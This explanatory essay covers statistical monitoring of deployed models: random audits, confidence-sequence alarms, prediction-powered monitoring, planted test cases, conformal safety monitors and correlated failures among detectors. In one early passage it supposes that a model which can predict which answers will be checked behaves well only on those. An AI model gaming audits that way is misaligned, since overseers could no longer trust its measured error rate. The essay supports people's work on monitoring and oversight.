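The objection to checking a random sample of the deployment data is that this is ordinary validation. Random selection gives the checked and unchecked data the same distribution, so the usual i.i.d. theorem carries the error rate from one to the other. The objection is mathematically correct. The two sides also came to agree that it matters which datasets are assumed to be similar, because the safety guarantee depends on similarity between the validation data and deployment, while similarity between the training and validation data helps the model perform well.

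They still disagreed about how people should check the answers. Advocates of verifiability would have a reviewer read the model's justification and decide whether it is convincing, which can be much easier than working out the answer from scratch. But this assumes that a convincing justification is correct. Proposals for AI debate, in which models argue opposing cases before a human judge, depend on a similar assumption.

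Both sides accept that the checks fail if the model can predict which answers people will check, since it could then behave well only on those. To guard against this, the engineers at the crossing can draw the sample after the system has answered. Even then, the guarantee covers average behaviour, not the worst case.

### What an audit can miss

If reviewers notice only 80% of errors, a sample of 300 in which they find none puts an upper bound of about 1.24% on the error rate, instead of 0.99%. If glare hides a child from both the classifier and the reviewer, no number of audits will reveal the error.

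An audit also covers only past images. If labelling takes a week, the bound applies to last week's images, and snow may have fallen since. Random selection supports conclusions only about the pool from which the audited images were drawn, so extending the bound to next week again requires an assumption about how conditions will change.

An audit would also probably miss a single fatal mistake, because the 300 audited images are about 0.3% of those the system accepted. Even if the audit found the mistake, it would be too late for the victim. Reviewing each answer before the system acts would prevent this, but that amounts to asking a mentor every time. Audits are more useful for errors that are common enough to appear in a sample and mild enough to correct afterwards.

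### Tracking the error rate as labels arrive

Engineers who audit every day and act on the first bad result will eventually act on one that occurred by chance. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives a method that allows continuous checking. It raises an alarm only when there is evidence that errors have become more common, whereas label-free martingales respond to departures from exchangeability even when the departures are harmless.

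1. Use labelled reference data to calculate an upper bound U on the model's original error rate. The chance that U is too low is at most δ₁.
2. As deployment labels arrive, keep updating a lower bound Lₜ on the average error rate since deployment began. This bound comes from a confidence sequence, for which the chance of ever being too high is at most δ₂, however long the monitor runs.
3. Raise an alarm when Lₜ exceeds U + ε, where ε is the increase that the engineers will tolerate.

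If the average error rate never rises by more than ε, a false alarm can happen only when one of the two bounds is wrong, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ₁ + δ₂. The method works for any loss with a known maximum, and labels can arrive late or in batches.

The reference data serve only as a record of past performance, so they don't have to resemble deployment. The engineers can also replace them with a fixed limit, such as an error rate of 2%. Deployment conditions can keep changing, but the proof assumes that the labelled examples are independent. The monitor measures the error rate only on labelled inputs, so these still have to be selected at random. If people label only the images that led to complaints, the measured rate doesn't cover the other images.

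Averaging over the whole deployment can delay an alarm. Suppose the first 10,000 audited images have an error rate of 1%, and the rate then jumps to 5%. The average reaches a limit of 2% only after the engineers audit another 3,333 images. They can avoid this delay by starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. The guarantee then concerns the average time to a false alarm, as it does for the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes another method for detecting harmful shifts, which has a shorter expected delay when the increase in errors is larger.

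### Combining human and machine labels

Human labels are expensive, so engineers may want a second model to supply more. But a shift that confuses the first model can confuse the second as well. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a small number of human labels to correct for this. At each step, they estimate the error rate as

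η × (machine-judged error rate on unlabelled inputs) + (true error rate on labelled inputs) − η × (machine-judged error rate on labelled inputs),

where η sets how much weight the machine labels receive. The machine-judged error rate is how often the deployed model's answer differs from the second model's.

Suppose η is 1 and the two models disagree on 6% of 15,000 unlabelled inputs. On 1,000 inputs with human labels, they disagree on 5%, but the deployed model is wrong on 4%. The estimated error rate is 6% + 4% − 5% = 5%. If the second model overstates the error rate by one percentage point, it does so on average in both groups, so the subtraction removes the excess.

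This correction requires the labelled and unlabelled inputs at each step to come from the same distribution, which engineers can arrange by choosing at random which inputs people label. The same kind of alarm rule as before then limits the chance of a false alarm, whatever the quality of the machine labels. Methods that use no human labels need assumptions about the accuracy or calibration of the model that replaces them.

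With n labelled and N unlabelled inputs at each step, the estimate varies least when η is

covariance between true and machine-judged errors / ((1 + n/N) × variance of machine-judged errors).

If the machine's judgements are unrelated to the real errors, the covariance is zero and the judgements do not affect the estimate. Zhang and colleagues calculate η from earlier data only, because using the current labels would bias the estimate.

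They tested the method on a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, that answered questions from several benchmarks. Each step had one human-labelled question and 15 unlabelled ones, and harder questions began to arrive at step 200. They also tested an image classifier on CIFAR-10 photographs with gradually increasing noise.

| Task | Average error rate passes the limit | Alarm with human and machine labels | Alarm with human labels only |
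|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model questions | Step 280 | About step 500 | About step 530 |
| Noisy images | Step 600 | About step 760 | About step 800 |

A method without human labels raised no alarm on the noisy images during the experiment. Machine labels helped, but only modestly on the language-model task. The monitor still took about 220 steps to raise an alarm after the error rate passed the limit. At 16 questions a step, the model received about 3,500 questions in that time.

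A better second model shortened the delay. On average, the alarm came at step 509 with a 3-billion-parameter model and at step 450 with GPT-4.1. With η fixed at 1, the smaller model's labels were almost useless, and the alarm came at step 528.

In separate runs without a harmful shift, the false-alarm rate stayed below its 15% target at every step. The detection experiments generally allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm. An operator who wanted a stricter limit would have to wait longer for a genuine alarm.

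### Planted test cases

Random audits may contain few or no novel inputs. To measure the detection rate more directly, engineers can insert inputs that they know should be flagged. At the crossing, they might add 200 pictures of horses to the images sent to a copy of the detector, so that the test doesn't affect the traffic lights. If the copy flags 170 of them, its estimated detection rate for such pictures is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 79% to 90%.

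This test uses the current model and threshold, so it can catch a drop in detection after an update. But it measures detection only for the kinds of input the engineers planted. An operator who tested one of Feng and colleagues' monitors only on jailbreaks, for example, would not have learned that it missed nearly all conversations with insecure code.

The planted inputs must also differ from real traffic only in the intended way. If the engineers paste horses into old photographs, the detector may respond to the unnatural edges, and its detection rate for real horses could be much lower.

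Planted cases can also test the reviewers. If engineers add 100 known mistakes to the audit queue and the reviewers catch 80, the engineers can estimate that the reviewers miss about 20% of other mistakes, provided those mistakes are similar to the planted ones.

### Monitoring safety directly

Lin and Lee (2025) argue in *Monitor and Recover* that systems controlling physical machines can handle many unfamiliar inputs safely, so flagging all of them causes unnecessary interruptions. They point out that over-cautious medical monitors have caused alarm fatigue, which endangers patients. Abstaining is also a poor option when no person is available to take over. Instead of detecting unfamiliar inputs and abstaining, they propose monitoring safety itself and changing unfamiliar data so that the system can continue to act.

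In their monitoring example, a model predicts a vehicle's path, and the monitor calculates how close that path comes to breaking a safety rule. Suppose the vehicle must stay at least 2 metres from every obstacle. If the closest the predicted path comes to one is 3.1 metres, the margin is 1.1 metres. If the prediction could be wrong by 1.5 metres, the monitor raises an alarm because the possible error is larger than the margin.

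The monitor sets this allowance for error by adaptive conformal prediction. This suits vehicles because their true path becomes known within seconds, without manual labeling. As with other uses of adaptive conformal inference, the guarantee holds under any shift, but only on average over the long run. If fog makes the sensors misjudge distances, the feedback may be wrong too. In simulations of autonomous vehicles, the monitor caught most violations in time even under shift, although Lin and Lee say it needs to be more computationally efficient to run in real time.

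Their example of recovery is a system that learns which image corrections, such as removing noise or adjusting contrast, bring a batch of images closer to the training distribution. The corrections partly restored the accuracy of image classifiers after changes in weather and image quality. This could help the camera on a foggy evening, but a horse would still not belong to any of the classifier's four classes, even in a clearer picture.

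Lin and Lee acknowledge that the safety monitor must also work well under distribution shift. How hard that is depends on the rule it enforces. A simple circuit can prevent two crossing streams of traffic from getting a green light at the same time, and no change in the images will affect it. A rule against giving cars a green light while someone is on the road is harder to enforce because the monitor has to detect the person.

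### A physical rule with a calibrated threshold

A monitor can use a law of physics and still depend on calibration. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) presents a monitor for language-model agents that schedule maintenance. A separate neural network uses sensor readings to predict how many more cycles a machine can run before it fails. The monitor uses the rule that a machine's remaining life never rises, and that it falls by at most one cycle per cycle of use.

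The machine's remaining life falls with each cycle, but the network's predictions don't always. The network might predict 80 remaining cycles and then, one cycle later, 84. The increase could come from ordinary prediction error or tampered sensor data. The engineers need a threshold for suspicious increases, and they have to base it on how much the predictions vary in normal use.

Arunkumar and colleagues first set the threshold by treating short windows of sensor data as exchangeable. They tested it on simulated data from 100 aircraft engines, with a target of handing at most 5% of normal windows to a person. The table shows the share the monitor actually handed over for each number of earlier predictions it used for comparison.

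| Earlier predictions used | Threshold set on separate windows | Threshold set on whole engine histories |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.0% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 7.7% | 3.0% |
| 30 | 2.7% | 2.7% |

Successive windows share 29 of their 30 cycles, so they are far from exchangeable. The monitor also leaves rejected predictions out of its comparison set. After one false alarm, it compares the next prediction with outdated ones, which can cause a run of further false alarms.

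Calibrating on whole engine histories avoids both problems, because the proof then requires only that the engines be exchangeable. But it leaves far fewer calibration examples. A 5% target requires at least 19 engine histories, and a 1% target at least 99. With only 50 histories for calibration, the monitor at the 1% target would never have raised an alarm.

The calibration engines must still resemble the deployed engines, including in how they wear out and in their operating conditions. When Arunkumar and colleagues broke this assumption in a simulation, the monitor handed over 4.0% of normal windows on average and 6.1% in the worst of ten repetitions. The effect was small in this case, but the theorem doesn't limit how large it can be when the assumption fails.

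### Combining several detectors

Combining several imperfect detectors may reduce the number of novel images missed. Suppose three detectors each miss 10% of novel images, and the system abstains if any of them flags the image. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same image only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose that 5% of novel images look ordinary to every detector that uses the camera. On the other 95%, each detector independently misses about 5.3%, so its overall miss rate is still 10%. The chance that all three miss a novel image is then

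0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 5.01%,

about fifty times the figure under independence. Adding more detectors of the same kind can't bring it below 5%.

The extra false alarms are a more certain drawback. If each of the three detectors flags 5% of ordinary images, the combined system flags about 14% if their alarms are independent, and a maximum of 15% if the alarms never coincide.

Less extreme differences between images also cause shared failures. If two equally good detectors fail independently on any given image, but some images are harder than others, then

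P(both miss) = (average miss rate)² + (variance of the miss rate between images).

The product of the two miss rates is correct only if every novel image is equally hard to detect.

N-version programming was based on a similar hope. Separate teams write programs for the same task, and the system uses the majority's output. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked students at two universities to write 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked separately, and every program had to pass 200 acceptance tests.

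The programs were individually very reliable. In a million further tests, six never failed, and 23 were correct more than 99.9% of the time. Given their individual failure rates, two or more programs would have failed together in about 126 tests if their failures had been independent. This happened in 1,255 tests, and in two of them eight programs failed at once. One pair from different universities failed together 325 times, compared with about two expected if their failures were independent.

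About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong results in borderline cases because of limited numerical precision. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder, so people working separately make the same mistakes.

Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. In the original paper, they had cautioned that the experiment covered only one small program. They concluded that multiple versions may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that they are useless.

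The idea has attracted new interest because language models have made programs much cheaper to write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes how people have begun to generate many versions of a program from the same specification. But models trained on much of the same text may make the same mistakes.

The language-model experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives indirect evidence of this. To find questions that would be hard for their 2-billion-parameter model, they kept those that a 7-billion-parameter model had got wrong. The smaller model's error rate rose as intended, so the two models shared some weaknesses. The researchers didn't measure how strongly the errors were correlated. Both models also belong to the Qwen family, and models from different developers might share fewer errors.

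Detectors can also fail together because they share a calibration set. Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated their jailbreak detectors on one set of benign prompts, and almost all of them exceeded their 5% target for false alarms on WildChat. Requiring several of the detectors to agree might have reduced the false alarms, but multiplying their targets would not have given the true combined rate.

Engineers can look for shared failures by giving the same planted cases to every detector and counting the cases that all of them miss. This works for common failures. But if two detectors each miss one novel input in a thousand, and their misses are independent, both should miss only one in a million. By the same arithmetic as for audits, confirming that rate would take about three million novel inputs without a joint miss. Butler and Finelli similarly argue that experiments on software can't justify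 assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need.

It is usually better for the detectors to depend on different things. Glare can make a camera fail but not a pressure sensor in the road, although a power cut could still disable both.

### When the fallback is unsafe

Even a perfect detector is only as useful as the action that follows an alarm. The system's total risk is

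P(accepted and harmful) + P(flagged) × P(harm from the fallback, given a flag).

Engineers can easily underestimate the last factor if they test the fallback only in ordinary conditions, because the system uses it mostly in unusual ones.

Suppose the road at the crossing is 15 metres wide and the timer gives pedestrians 15 seconds. Someone who walks at 1.2 metres per second crosses in 12.5 seconds. On ice, the same person might slow to 0.8 metres per second and need almost 19 seconds. The detector could correctly flag every snowy image and still hand control to a timer that leaves people in the road when the cars get a green light.

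Whether stopping is safe also depends on the system. Knight and Leveson describe a railway control system in the Gothenburg area that ran two programs and switched the signals to red if the programs' outputs differed. A train can usually wait at a red signal. The Airbus A310 also used two programs to control its wing slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed by too much. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so this was acceptable only because backup procedures let the crew keep flying and land safely.

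Human fallbacks can become overloaded. Suppose one operator supervises 100 crossings and can handle five at a time. If each crossing needs help 2% of the time and the requests are independent, more than five rarely need it at once. But when snow falls on the whole city, all 100 may need help at the same time. The operator's average workload in ordinary weather doesn't predict this overload.

To measure such risks, engineers can audit flagged inputs as well as accepted ones. They choose some alarms at random and check whether the fallback was safe in the conditions that triggered them. Before the first snowfall they have no snow alarms to review, so they would need to test the timer on an icy road or give pedestrians more time in advance.
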